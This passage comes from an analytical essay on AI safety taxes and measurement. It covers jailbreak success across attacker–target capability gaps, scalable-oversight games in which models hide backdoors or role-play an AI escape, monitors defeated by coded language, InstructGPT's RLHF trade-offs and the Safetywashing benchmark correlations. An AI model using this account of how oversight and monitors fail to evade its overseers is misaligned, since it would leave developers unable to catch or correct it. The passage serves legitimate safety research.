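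Expert hours also become a less stable unit as experts get better tools. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. With such a tool, testers could need much less time to jailbreak a model that used to take seven hours, even though the model has not changed.

### Attackers that improve along with the models

A safety score can rise for years against an attacker whose abilities stay the same, while real attackers succeed as often as before because they use newer tools. To tell whether a higher score means better protection against real attackers, researchers have to vary the attacker as well as the target.

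Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, did this with more than 600 pairs of language models, one attacking and the other defending. They removed the attackers' safety training so that they would cooperate, and gave them up to 25 attempts at each harmful request. They measured capability by each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, and defined the gap between attacker a and target t as

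gap = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(t / (1 − t)).

Attacks usually worked when the attacker was at least as capable as the target, and their success rate fell quickly once the target was more capable. For the typical target, the success rate p follows ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79, where the gap is how far the attacker's capability exceeds the target's.

Panfilov and colleagues treat a human attacker as a model with a fixed score of 89.8%. The table gives their curve's results for that attacker and for one that always matches the target.

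| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Success of the fixed attacker | Success of an attacker that matches the target |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 31% |
| 89.8% | 31% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% | 31% |

Testing only with the fixed attacker would show an enormous improvement in safety, even though safety against the improving attacker had not changed. Conversely, a stronger attacker can make a model already on the market less safe without any change to the model.

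AISI's data seem to contradict the idea that more capable targets are harder to attack. In a public competition with human attackers, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted. Panfilov and colleagues' targets ranged from a one-billion-parameter model to OpenAI's o3, a wide range that makes the effect of capability easier to see. Among leading models, differences in safety work probably matter more than differences in capability. Even in the Panfilov experiments, four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their capability would predict, apparently because of heavy safety training. People also learn from each successful trick, which the automated attackers in those experiments did not, so a test score is a crude proxy for a human attacker's ability.

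The outcome also depends on how much computing power attackers and defenders use. The paper that followed FAR.AI's film-review experiments, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), compared the computing power used for attacks with that used for training against them. When both sides doubled their computing power, attacks succeeded more often at every model size studied. As an illustration, if the computing power needed for a successful attack grows with the square root of the computing power used for defense, a developer has to use four times as much to make attackers use twice as much. Safety then has no strict ceiling, but the developer eventually can't afford more defense. The paper also found signs that defense could gain the advantage with larger models in the long run.

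### Overseeing a system that may be misaligned

Researchers can count an outside attacker's costs in cases of misuse, but they have no agreed scale for the danger that comes from a misaligned system itself. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a paper on AI systems that do AI research, proposes one candidate, the oversight gap, which is the amount of oversight needed minus the amount achieved. The paper doesn't put an absolute number on the oversight needed, and looks only at what would raise or lower it. It also separates the oversight a company could achieve from what it does achieve, since a company may skip checks to save time or money. The oversight a company could achieve is close to a safety ceiling.

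A more measurable candidate is how often a weaker overseer catches a stronger system misbehaving. Methods that let weaker systems reliably supervise stronger ones go by the name of scalable oversight. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which an overseer rated G beats an opponent rated H with probability

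1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

An overseer 400 points behind in a game therefore wins about one time in 11. Engels and colleagues measured models' general capability separately from their skill at each game, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They assume that as general capability increases, skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once more capability doesn't help. The slope of the line differed between games, and between overseers and their opponents.

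They then used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points more capable than the first overseer. The estimates allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks an even stronger one.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side after two models argue | 51.7% |
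| Mafia | Identify a player who is secretly working against the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played crisis | 9.4% |

By this estimate, the judge in Debate has almost no useful ability to oversee, because a coin flip would be right 50% of the time. The estimate for Debate is still by far the best of the four games, and oversight fails about nine times in ten in the other three.

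Nested oversight helps only when overseers have an advantage over equally capable opponents. Suppose that this advantage is 400 points and that skill rises point for point with capability. Against an opponent 400 points more capable, a single check succeeds half the time. With a middle model halfway between them, each check succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. Adding a second middle model lowers the chance that every check succeeds to 56%, because one more check can fail. Without the advantage, a single check succeeds 9% of the time, and two checks both succeed only 6% of the time. Nested oversight therefore has its own ceiling, and adding more steps eventually lowers the chance of success.

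The slopes suggest which kinds of oversight might keep working as models improve. In Debate and Wargames, overseers got better with general capability, while their opponents hardly did. In Backdoor Code, the opponents improved faster, but only because stronger models wrote backdoors that worked more often, not because they were better at hiding working ones. That advantage should stop growing once nearly all of their backdoors work, so a linear extrapolation of the results is probably too pessimistic about code review.

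None of the models in these games was misaligned. Engels and colleagues told them to play a role, and a model acting out an escape may behave very differently from one that is really trying to escape. Chatbot Arena ratings also partly reflect which answers people like. The percentages are best read as a demonstration of how to measure oversight. The finding most likely to last is that the success of oversight depends on the gap in capability between the two systems and on the kind of task.

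Later work explicitly assumes a weak overseer. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a judge chooses between the answers of two advisers, at least one of which is more capable than the judge. When the advisers agree, the judge almost always accepts their answer. This limits the judge's accuracy, however well it handles disagreements. If the advisers give the same wrong answer in 5% of cases, the judge can be right in at most about 95%. Advisers built from similar models would lower that limit because they are likely to share mistakes.

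### Whether today's ceiling applies to stronger models

There is some evidence that safety measurements carry over to stronger models. AISI's results suggest that resistance to misuse depends mainly on the work put into safeguards. If so, a developer can reuse good defenses on the next model and keep much of the benefit. Rules based on the capability gap have also passed a modest test. Panfilov and colleagues fitted a curve to attacks on Qwen2.5 models, and it closely matched the results for more capable commercial models not used in the fitting.

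That successful prediction was for models one step ahead of those already measured, and it could have failed for a different model family. The early Llama models were far harder to attack than the general trend implied, but later Llama models returned to the trend. A curve based on the early ones would have greatly overestimated the safety of the later ones. Small models can also lack an ability that larger ones have. In the film-review experiments, training against a weak attack gave some protection against a different, stronger attack only in models above roughly 100 million parameters, so tests on the smallest models would have underestimated the ceiling.

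Greater capability can also defeat a safeguard that used to work. AISI points out that an attacker and a capable model may be able to converse in a language or code that a weaker monitoring program can't read. The system would then be less safe, even though the monitor was no worse than before. The problem is worse for misalignment, because the model itself is the attacker and improves with every release. A monitor's reliability at catching today's model is therefore little evidence that it could catch a model much further ahead of it.

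The required level of safety also rises with capability, as in Cotton-Barratt's safety tax functions. A ceiling that is high enough at first could therefore become too low even if it doesn't change.

A safety ceiling measured today is reasonable evidence about the next model if the safeguards are similar, the testers use the best current attacks, and the overseer improves as fast as the system it monitors. It is weak evidence about systems several generations ahead. Developers would learn more by testing the same safeguard at several gaps in capability between the overseer and the monitored system, including gaps larger than any they expect soon. They could then detect a decline before they depended on the safeguard. They can do this now by pairing their strongest models with outdated monitors, though the test works only if the strong model tries hard to evade them.

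## When a safety technique makes a system more capable

Developers often see performance rise after safety training. Sometimes this is because the model can solve problems that were beyond it before, as with technique C in the invented example. But the training may only have helped the model use abilities it already had, made its answers more agreeable to customers, or reassured a cautious buyer enough to use the model in more of its business.

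Elicitation means getting a model to show abilities it already has. A pretrained model may fail a question it could answer because it continues the text instead of replying to it. To find out how much of an improvement is elicitation, researchers can give the untreated model as much help as possible without retraining it, for instance by putting worked examples in the prompt. The remaining gap between the untreated and treated models is the most ability that the training can have added, since a better prompt might have closed more of it. In one experiment by Askell and colleagues, a prompt noticeably improved the scores of models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters that had been trained further on code. Elicitation explains that whole gain, because a prompt doesn't change a model's weights.

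Customers may prefer a model after a safety technique is applied because it is more polite or keeps to the length they asked for. To test whether it is also more capable, researchers can compare the treated and untreated models on tasks with checkable answers, making sure the untreated model isn't marked down for its format. If people prefer the treated model but it solves no more of the tasks, it has become more useful but not more capable.

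A safeguard can also increase a product's use without changing the model. A bank that rejected a chatbot may buy it once a filter stops it from leaking account details, which raises the developer's revenue. The developer can test whether the filter also changed the system's performance by running the system with and without it, on the same tasks and with the same tools.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT is a well-documented case in which these effects are mixed together. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote answers to some 13,000 prompts for the model to imitate, then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. These rankings were the human feedback for RLHF.

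The contractors preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on prompts from OpenAI's customers, even when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. Others who had supplied no training data had similar preferences, so the result didn't just reflect the taste of the people who had. The small model was better at giving people what they had asked for, but it would be odd to conclude that it had more general ability than a model over 100 times its size.

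Comparing models of equal size shows how much of the improvement was elicitation. Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt 71% of the time. On the Elo scale used in chess, prompting roughly halved InstructGPT's lead, from about 300 points to about 155. Two of the researchers spent an hour each looking for that prompt, so a longer search might have closed more of the gap.

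The training took little computing power compared with pretraining. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a quadrillion operations per second for a day. Training the model to imitate the contractors' answers took 4.9 and the final reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2% of the pretraining total. Leike's higher estimate of the cost also included researchers' time and payments to the contractors. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was a better use of money than training larger ones.

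The first version of the training also did damage. Scores fell below GPT-3's on two tests of reading comprehension, SQuAD and DROP, on HellaSwag, which tests common sense, and on translation from French to English. To repair this, the researchers changed what the model was trying to maximize during reinforcement learning to

reward − β × ln(p / p₀) + γ × ln q.

Here p is the probability that the model gives to its answer, and p₀ is the probability that the version trained only on imitation would have given it. The second term therefore penalizes the model for drifting too far from its starting point. In the third term, which was new, q is the probability that the model gives to a passage of ordinary pretraining text, so this term rewards the model for still predicting such text well.

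With the new term, the performance losses shrank on every test, and contractors liked the answers about as much as before. The model scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still lower on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Simply raising β, which holds the model closer to its starting point, worked less well because the reward dropped a good deal and the DROP and SQuAD scores never fully recovered.

The same project therefore supports different labels, depending on what a researcher compares.

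| Comparison | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT and GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation | InstructGPT scores lower | Tax |
| InstructGPT and plain GPT-3 on customers' prompts | People prefer InstructGPT 85% of the time | Capability gain, if usefulness counts as capability |
| InstructGPT and GPT-3 with worked examples | People prefer InstructGPT 71% of the time | A smaller gain, because part of the first was elicitation |
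| Training with and without pretraining text | Similar preference, smaller losses on tests | Cost reduction |

InstructGPT was modestly less capable than GPT-3 if capability means the average score on public benchmarks. But benchmarks of that period covered little of what customers did with the models. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on each of two large collections of benchmark-style tasks, and contractors preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. A measure of capability that included writing and brainstorming would probably have shown a gain.

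It is also hard to say how much the training improved safety. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on one test, and in tasks such as summarizing it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When asked to be respectful, it wrote about 25% fewer toxic passages than GPT-3. Without that request it was no less toxic, and when asked for toxic text it wrote much more than GPT-3 did. The contractors who ranked answers for training had put helpfulness first, so the model learned to follow instructions. For a well-meaning user, the gains in safety and usefulness therefore overlapped considerably.

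### The case for keeping capability out of safety research

Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to measure capability externalities and preferably avoid them. Instead of training models on people's preferences between answers, they suggest teaching models lasting human values, such as friendship and wellbeing, which contain much less information about how to do a task well.

They divide truthfulness in a similar way. A model becomes more truthful if it knows more, if its confidence better matches how often it is right, or if it stops asserting things it represents internally as false. Knowing more is general capability, so they advise safety researchers to work on confidence and honesty. InstructGPT's better score for truthful answers mixes the three.

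In *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a 2022 series of posts, Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside asked, for each area of safety research, how much general progress in AI would help with the problem and how much solving the problem would help general progress. They think methods that make a model avoid gaining unnecessary power would lower its capability a little, because it would have fewer options. General progress probably makes power-seeking a worse problem, because seeking power works better for a more capable system. Research on honesty also looks fairly separate from capability, though a good lie detector might reveal knowledge that a model had kept hidden and so help developers build a stronger model.

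They accept, however, that capability gains may be worth having if safety research becomes impossible without them. They also don't want to make models weaker for its own sake, because developers would be less likely to use a method that did this. Safety that only makes a product easier to sell may also bring dangerous AI closer, but they think this effect is very small compared with that of direct work on capability.

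The research areas with the smallest capability side effects can have the highest safety tax. Hendrycks and Woodside admit that a power-averse model would be worth less to companies, and especially to armies at war. A research programme that avoided every capability gain could produce methods that nobody under pressure wants to use.

The line between safety and capability also depends on what capability means. *When is AI safety research harmful* points out that if a capable system is one that does what its principal (the person or company it works for) wants, safety research improves capability almost by definition, since the principal presumably doesn't want a catastrophe. Hendrycks and Mazeika avoid this problem by defining general capability as accuracy, reasoning and planning on typical tasks. Their definition is easier to measure, but it leaves unclear whether following instructions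 counts as safety or capability.

### The case for a negative tax

The company AE Studio takes nearly the opposite view. In *The case for a negative alignment tax*, it says that enormous sums are going into more capable AI and that it doesn't expect anyone to stop this. It argues that a technique that makes models both safer and better will therefore spread by itself, because a developer that leaves it out will fall behind.

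*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes part of the same argument. It treats unwillingness to pay as a weakness that many safety techniques share. Developers often combine several defenses, hoping that one will hold when another fails, but a company in a hurry may drop all the expensive ones at once.

*Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* defines alignment taxes and windfalls by their effect on profit. A tax is an investment that should help align very powerful future AI but lowers a company's profit over the next 3 to 12 months. A windfall is an alignment investment that raises profit. Companies can choose only among the taxes and windfalls they know about, so researchers can influence them by finding and advertising new windfalls. A filter that wins a bank as a customer would count as a windfall even though it adds no capability.

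The evidence for negative alignment taxes is weaker than the argument for them. AE Studio's main example is RLHF, which it says made GPT-4 both more useful and better aligned than the base model. Several readers replied that RLHF combines two kinds of training. Teaching the model to answer questions makes it more useful and arguably more dangerous, while teaching it to refuse dangerous requests makes it safer and slightly less useful. If raters had rewarded only helpfulness, the model would probably have been even more useful, so the safety part of RLHF has a positive tax compared with that baseline.

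The company also cites OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which did about four times better on a difficult jailbreak test. The company credits a method that rewards each step of the model's reasoning, but OpenAI's public documents didn't confirm that it used this method. A later essay, AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, adds Lin and colleagues' weight averaging to the list. That method reduced the tax without eliminating it, so it is an example of cost reduction.

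AE Studio answers that some undiscovered techniques may by their nature improve both safety and capability, unlike methods that a developer can use for one or the other. Its preferred candidate is to build concern for other people's interests into a model's own goals. This is speculative, and AE Studio's survey of more than 100 alignment researchers is weak support. About 70% disagreed with ruling out alignment research that has some probability of advancing capability. But that probability could be tiny, and a researcher could reject a blanket ban and still want to keep capability gains small.

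A more serious objection is that the average alignment tax can be negative while the tax on extremely powerful systems is positive. Alignment work might improve most of today's products, yet the easiest way to build an extremely powerful system might still be an unsafe one. Developers would then adopt the profitable techniques but not the expensive one they needed. AE Studio accepts the distinction, but replies that a technique strong enough to draw developers towards safe designs would still reduce the danger. It is unknown whether any technique is that strong.

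Some critics think that RLHF even makes matters worse by hiding failures, because it teaches a model to avoid what people recognize as bad and leaves bad behaviour that looks fine. AE Studio agrees that RLHF probably won't work for much more powerful systems, but points out that without such training, current models would explain bomb-making to anyone who asked. Both can be right, because the critics are worried about future systems and AE Studio is talking about misuse of current ones.

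AE Studio, like Hendrycks and Mazeika, wants safety to advance faster than capability and safety features to cost less. They disagree mainly about how much harm a capability gain does, which depends on whether the same gain would have come soon anyway.

### How much RLHF sped up AI

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Paul Christiano (2023), who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, defends the work done between 2017 and 2020. He argues that the simplest plausible ways to align AI involve people judging what a model does, and that researchers needed to build a basic version before they could study where it fails. He adds that more ambitious proposals, such as having two models debate in front of a human judge, use the same techniques.

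Christiano thinks RLHF had little effect on the pace of AI. Training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and RLHF became commercially important only later, by which time other people would have developed it. Few people work on safety and they aren't trying to speed AI up, so their accidental contribution should usually be a small part of total progress. Holding RLHF back might also have done harm, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then had a more sudden shock. Christiano's self-described wild guess is that his own involvement brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

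A critic replied that ChatGPT, released in November 2022, owed most of its success to RLHF. The critic argued that ChatGPT had advanced AI as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano gave more credit to a stronger underlying model and a free, convenient chat window, and thought that training the model to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

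In OpenAI's tests, contractors preferred the full InstructGPT 73.4% of the time over a version trained only to imitate people's answers. That is a clear difference in quality, but it doesn't show how many fewer people would have used a slightly worse chatbot. The critic also pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023, which reportedly had no RLHF and soon became notorious for hostile replies. Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained it badly, because it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

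Christiano's and the critic's estimates were closer than the tone of their argument suggested. The critic was thinking of total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, of which $10 billion is 2% to 5%. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, and the critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks. Both guesses cover the whole product, so RLHF's share must be smaller. The critic was also worried that ChatGPT had drawn more companies into the race, which a figure in weeks doesn't measure.

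If others would soon have invented RLHF anyway, the case against the early work is weaker, but so is the case for it, because the work only made the safety benefits arrive sooner. Christiano accepts this and values the earlier start on harder problems. On balance, the harm from RLHF's capability gain looks modest, but for reasons specific to RLHF. A technique that nobody else was likely to find, and that directly improved planning or research ability, would need a separate defense. Christiano likewise doesn't treat every improvement to RLHF as progress in alignment.

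### Whether safety research needs more capable models

Capability research may also help safety. In 2023 Anthropic said that the need to do safety research on the most advanced models was a major reason it existed, and OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that the company's best safety work had come from its most capable models. If safety research in general depends on such models, avoiding capability work would hold back safety research.

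A study published in September 2026 examined 521 papers and posts from 2019 to 2025, taken from three yearly reviews of technical AI safety. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated how far each work's main result depended on access to the most capable AI of its time. A score of 1 meant the result needed no experiments on AI models, as with a set of mathematical definitions. A 2 meant weaker models were enough. A 3 meant stronger models improved the work but weaker ones also showed the main effect, and a 4 meant the result required a frontier model. A work didn't get a 4 just for using a frontier model. GPT-5.6 Sol could score 477 of the works.

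| Works | Score 1 or 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 477 | 64.4% | 32.9% | 2.7% |
| The 96 most cited for their age | 44.8% | 47.9% | 7.3% |
| From leading AI companies | 47.3% | 46.6% | 6.1% |
| From elsewhere, where known | 70.7% | 28.2% | 1.1% |

Frontier models were rarely necessary, even in the most cited work, but they were often helpful, more so in some subfields than others. All 43 works on theory scored 1 or 2, as did 86.5% of the 104 on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In evaluations and benchmarks, 62.5% scored 3. Control and monitoring had the largest share of 4s, at 8.9%, which makes sense because researchers can't tell whether a monitor works by testing it on a model too weak to evade it.

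The ratings are rough. The study's author checked only ten by hand and agreed with five. The other five were one step apart, and the model had given the higher score in four. None of the ten involved a score of 4, so that category's reliability is untested. Rewording the instructions on a sample of 100 works moved the share of 4s between 0% and 5%, and the share of 3s between 30% and 40%. The finding that few works need a frontier model therefore looks more reliable than the exact size of the middle group. The study also leaves out unpublished work inside AI companies, where dependence on frontier models may well be highest.

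A more basic limit is that the scores measure dependence only on the best model of the day, while a good deal of safety research depends on capability advances from a few years earlier. For example, a 2024 experiment on Llama 2, by then well behind the frontier, scores 2, but nobody could have run it in 2019. The change in scores over time hints at this dependence. The share of works scoring 1 or 2 was 88.0% for 2019 to 2022, fell to 61.3% in 2023, after capable chat models became available, and has hardly changed since. Past capability progress seems to have given safety researchers much of their subject matter, even if they didn't need the newest model to study it.

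This fits Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice to let others advance capability and use the results later, at least for research in theory and interpretability. It fits less well for control research, which needs a strong model to test against. Faster progress also leaves researchers less time with each model, as *Against racing to AGI* argues. Since most of the work in the study didn't need a frontier model, many safety researchers may gain more from extra time than from a better model.

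## The 2024 study that correlated safety benchmarks with capability

In 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika asked researchers to check whether a method that improves safety also improves capability. Two years later they and ten colleagues, mostly at the Center for AI Safety, applied a similar check to safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024). They calculated how closely the scores of dozens of language models on common safety benchmarks followed the models' general capability. On around half of the benchmarks, the correlation was so strong that a developer could expect a higher safety score just from training a larger model.

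The numbers are now out of date. All the models had open weights and were released in 2024 or earlier, and GPT-4o, which the researchers compared separately, was already much more capable.

Safetywashing, as Ren and colleagues define it, is mistaking a technique for safety research when it improves safety no more than it improves other things. It doesn't require dishonesty. Readers may treat a paper as safety work because a safety team wrote it, a grant applicant may describe ordinary capability research in terms that a safety funder likes, and a company may quote a rising safety score when the public is worried. The study measures how many benchmarks make safetywashing possible, but not how often it happens.

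### One number for capability

Ren and colleagues first made two grids of benchmark scores, one for 26 chat models and one for 27 base models, which had only been pretrained. Each grid had a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and the mathematics tests MATH and GSM8K. They then standardized each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Otherwise, a benchmark with scores between 10 and 80 would count for far more than one with scores between 70 and 80.

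To turn the 12 standardized scores into one, they used principal component analysis. It finds the weighted sum

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

that varies most from model to model. Here z₁ to z₁₂ are a model's standardized scores, and the squares of the weights w₁ to w₁₂ must add up to 1. The result is the first principal component. A benchmark that largely agrees with the others about which models are strong gets a large weight, and one with an eccentric ranking gets a small weight. A plain average would probably have given very similar results, according to a reply under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024), by adamk, Ren and colleagues, the researchers' own post about the study.

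The chat models' capability scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen model, which has half a billion parameters, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. Zero is the group's average, so the scores are useful only for comparing models within the group.

One capability score can summarize 12 benchmarks only if their results are strongly correlated. Each benchmark's standardized scores have a variance of 1, so the total variance is 12. The capability score accounted for 70.8% of this total among the chat models and 78.3% among the base models. If every pair of benchmarks had the same correlation r, the share would be (1 + 11r)/12. The average correlation between capability benchmarks was 0.675 for the chat models, which gives 70%, close to the 70.8% that Ren and colleagues found. The remaining variation includes real differences in what models are good at. Among the chat models, for instance, MATH correlated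 least with the capability score.

Among the base models, the capability score also had a 96.5% correlation with training compute. This is good evidence that the score measures something general, because compute wasn't used to calculate it. Where a developer hadn't published a model's training compute, Ren and colleagues estimated it as 6 × parameters × training tokens. By this formula, training a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10²² operations.

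### Comparing two rankings

For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues tested the same models, reversed the score where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and calculated its Spearman correlation with the capability score. Spearman's method looks only at the order of the models. Rank n models by capability and again by safety, and let d be the difference between a model's two ranks. If there are no ties, the correlation is

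1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 in safety. Four of the models' ranks differ by one place, so the squared differences d² sum to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100%, opposite rankings give −100%, and unrelated rankings give a correlation near zero.

Ren and colleagues call the result the capabilities correlation and treat anything below 40% as low. With 26 models, a correlation above roughly 40% is also unlikely to be due to chance. They set no exact threshold for a high correlation, but they offer two comparisons. Capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, and mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that test similar skills, correlate at 81.5%.

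The study's appendix gives each capability benchmark's correlation with the capability score. For chat models, these correlations range from 61.5% to 89.7%, though they are slightly inflated because each benchmark is part of the score. A safety benchmark with a correlation in that range follows general capability about as closely as an ordinary capability benchmark does.

Because rank correlation ignores how far apart scores are, a benchmark on which every model scores between 70 and 71 could still have a 100% correlation with capability. Nobody could present a gain of less than one point as a breakthrough, and a real safety technique might stand out because scores otherwise vary so little. Ren and colleagues therefore say that the risk of safetywashing is greatest when scores both correlate with capability and rise steeply with it, though they report mainly correlations.

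### Results for the chat models

The table gives the capabilities correlation for selected benchmarks, and the correlation with training compute across the models with a compute estimate. On every benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 88.8% | 91.6% |
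| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| ANLI | Answering questions written to fool older models | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| TruthfulQA | Choosing a true answer over a common misconception | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer in conversation | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% | 34.2% |
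| CrowS-Pairs | Not favoring stereotyped sentences | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not assuming a stereotype when facts are missing | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| GCG jailbreaks | Resisting text found by automated search | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts collected from real users | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| TAP jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that another model refines | −42.8% | −22.5% |
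| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, chemistry | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −81.1% | −83.0% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −86.0% | −85.7% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −87.5% | −91.1% |

Most of the benchmarks most correlated with capability are exams with right answers, so capable models unsurprisingly do well on them. The study includes QuALITY and GPQA because researchers use them in scalable oversight experiments. Their high correlations show that a rising score on either test is no evidence of better oversight. But a good oversight experiment measures how much a method helps the weaker overseer, so the correlations don't show that oversight research is capability research.

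MT-Bench uses language models as graders instead of an answer key, but its correlation with capability is as high as GPQA's. Its grading is designed to match human preferences, and people prefer competent answers. Chatbot Arena ratings had a somewhat lower correlation, at 62.1%. Ren and colleagues conclude that "alignment" in the sense of pleasing users is hard to distinguish from capability, which fits the earlier evidence about RLHF.

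### Similar benchmarks with different results

Two benchmarks from the same research area can give opposite results, as happens with resistance to deliberate attacks. People wrote ANLI's questions to fool the best models of the time, and more capable models handle them better. AdvGLUE adds typos, rewordings and distracting sentences to an older set of language tests. Its correlation with capability was 65.5%, against 61.7% for the unaltered tests, so the attacks did not separate robustness from capability. Jailbreak benchmarks had weak or moderately negative correlations with capability.

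The study found the same split in image recognition. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of hard-to-classify natural photographs, had a correlation of 97.9% with ordinary accuracy, while resistance to tiny pixel changes designed to cause mistakes had a correlation of −41.8%.

The bias benchmark BBQ has two halves, both made up of questions that invite a stereotyped answer. In the ambiguous half, the text doesn't contain enough information to answer. In the other half it does, so the model mainly has to read carefully, and scores on this half had a 76.8% correlation with capability. BBQ includes this half as a contrast to the ambiguous one, but Google reported it as a safety result for its Gemma models. Ren and colleagues criticize this as the kind of use that leads to safetywashing.

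The difficulty of a test can matter as much as its subject. IFEval, which checks whether a model follows simple instructions such as a word limit, had a correlation of 57.8% with capability. RuLES, which gives a model rules to follow in a short scenario, had a correlation of 41.6% for straightforward cases and only 16.1% when the user tried to trick the model into breaking a rule.

Ren and colleagues compare these results with the verbal arguments people make for and against each research area. One argument about robustness is that resisting poison better doesn't make a person more intelligent, so robustness must be separate from capability. Another is that a truly intelligent system wouldn't fall for trivial tricks. Both can sound convincing, but each fits some robustness benchmarks and not others. The researchers conclude that a benchmark's correlation with capability has to be measured.

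*Safetywashing* also makes a broader claim, that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to machine learning research. Here "alignment theory" means choosing research problems through long chains of abstract argument about AI risk, and excludes more general speculation about what could go wrong. The results support the case for measuring, but they are weak evidence for the broader claim. Nobody recorded the theorists' predictions beforehand, and an argument about systems far beyond human ability could be right even if it fails for the chat models of 2024.

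### How to read a negative correlation

A negative correlation means that more capable models got worse safety scores, but the reason differs from benchmark to benchmark.

WMDP tests hazardous knowledge, and its safety score falls with every right answer. More capable models tend to score worse because they know more about most subjects, including dangerous ones. If right answers raised the score instead, WMDP would look like another capability benchmark. As scored, it is hard to use for safetywashing because a developer can't improve the result by making its model more capable. The developer has to remove the hazardous knowledge or accept a weaker model. The score doesn't measure whether a model would share that knowledge with a user who asked.

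For sycophancy, the negative correlation reflects a change in behavior, as more capable models were more likely to repeat back the answer the user preferred. The correlation was almost the same among base models, at −65.6%, so chat training doesn't seem to have created the trend. Perhaps stronger models are better at working out what the user wants to hear. In their post, adamk and colleagues expected the trend to change, because TruthfulQA had also seemed less closely tied to capability among weaker models.

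For jailbreaks, the safety score is the share of attacks that fail. Among base models, the correlations between this score and capability ranged from −61.5% to −79.2% for the three kinds of jailbreak in the table. Base models have had no refusal training, so the trend may partly reflect competence, since a weak model can fail to write a usable harmful answer even when it complies. The correlations among chat models were much closer to zero, so training had weakened the tendency for stronger models to be easier to misuse but had not reversed it.

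The study's results on one benchmark, MACHIAVELLI, support no conclusion. The benchmark is a set of text adventure games that records how much power a model seeks and how much harm it does. In the preprint, the correlations for chat models are between −46% and −53%, meaning that more capable models behaved worse. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, they are between 46% and 55%, and Ren and colleagues write that power-seeking decreases with scale. The sizes are so similar that one version probably has the wrong sign. Ren and colleagues also note in the preprint that scores changed little from model to model, so even the correct sign might not matter much.

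### How the Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy

A safety metric can correlate with capability even when the property it is meant to measure is separate from capability. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so it should get 70% of answers right when it is 70% confident. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better.

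Take two perfectly calibrated models. One is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident, and the other is right 90% of the time and always 90% confident. Their Brier scores are

0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

and

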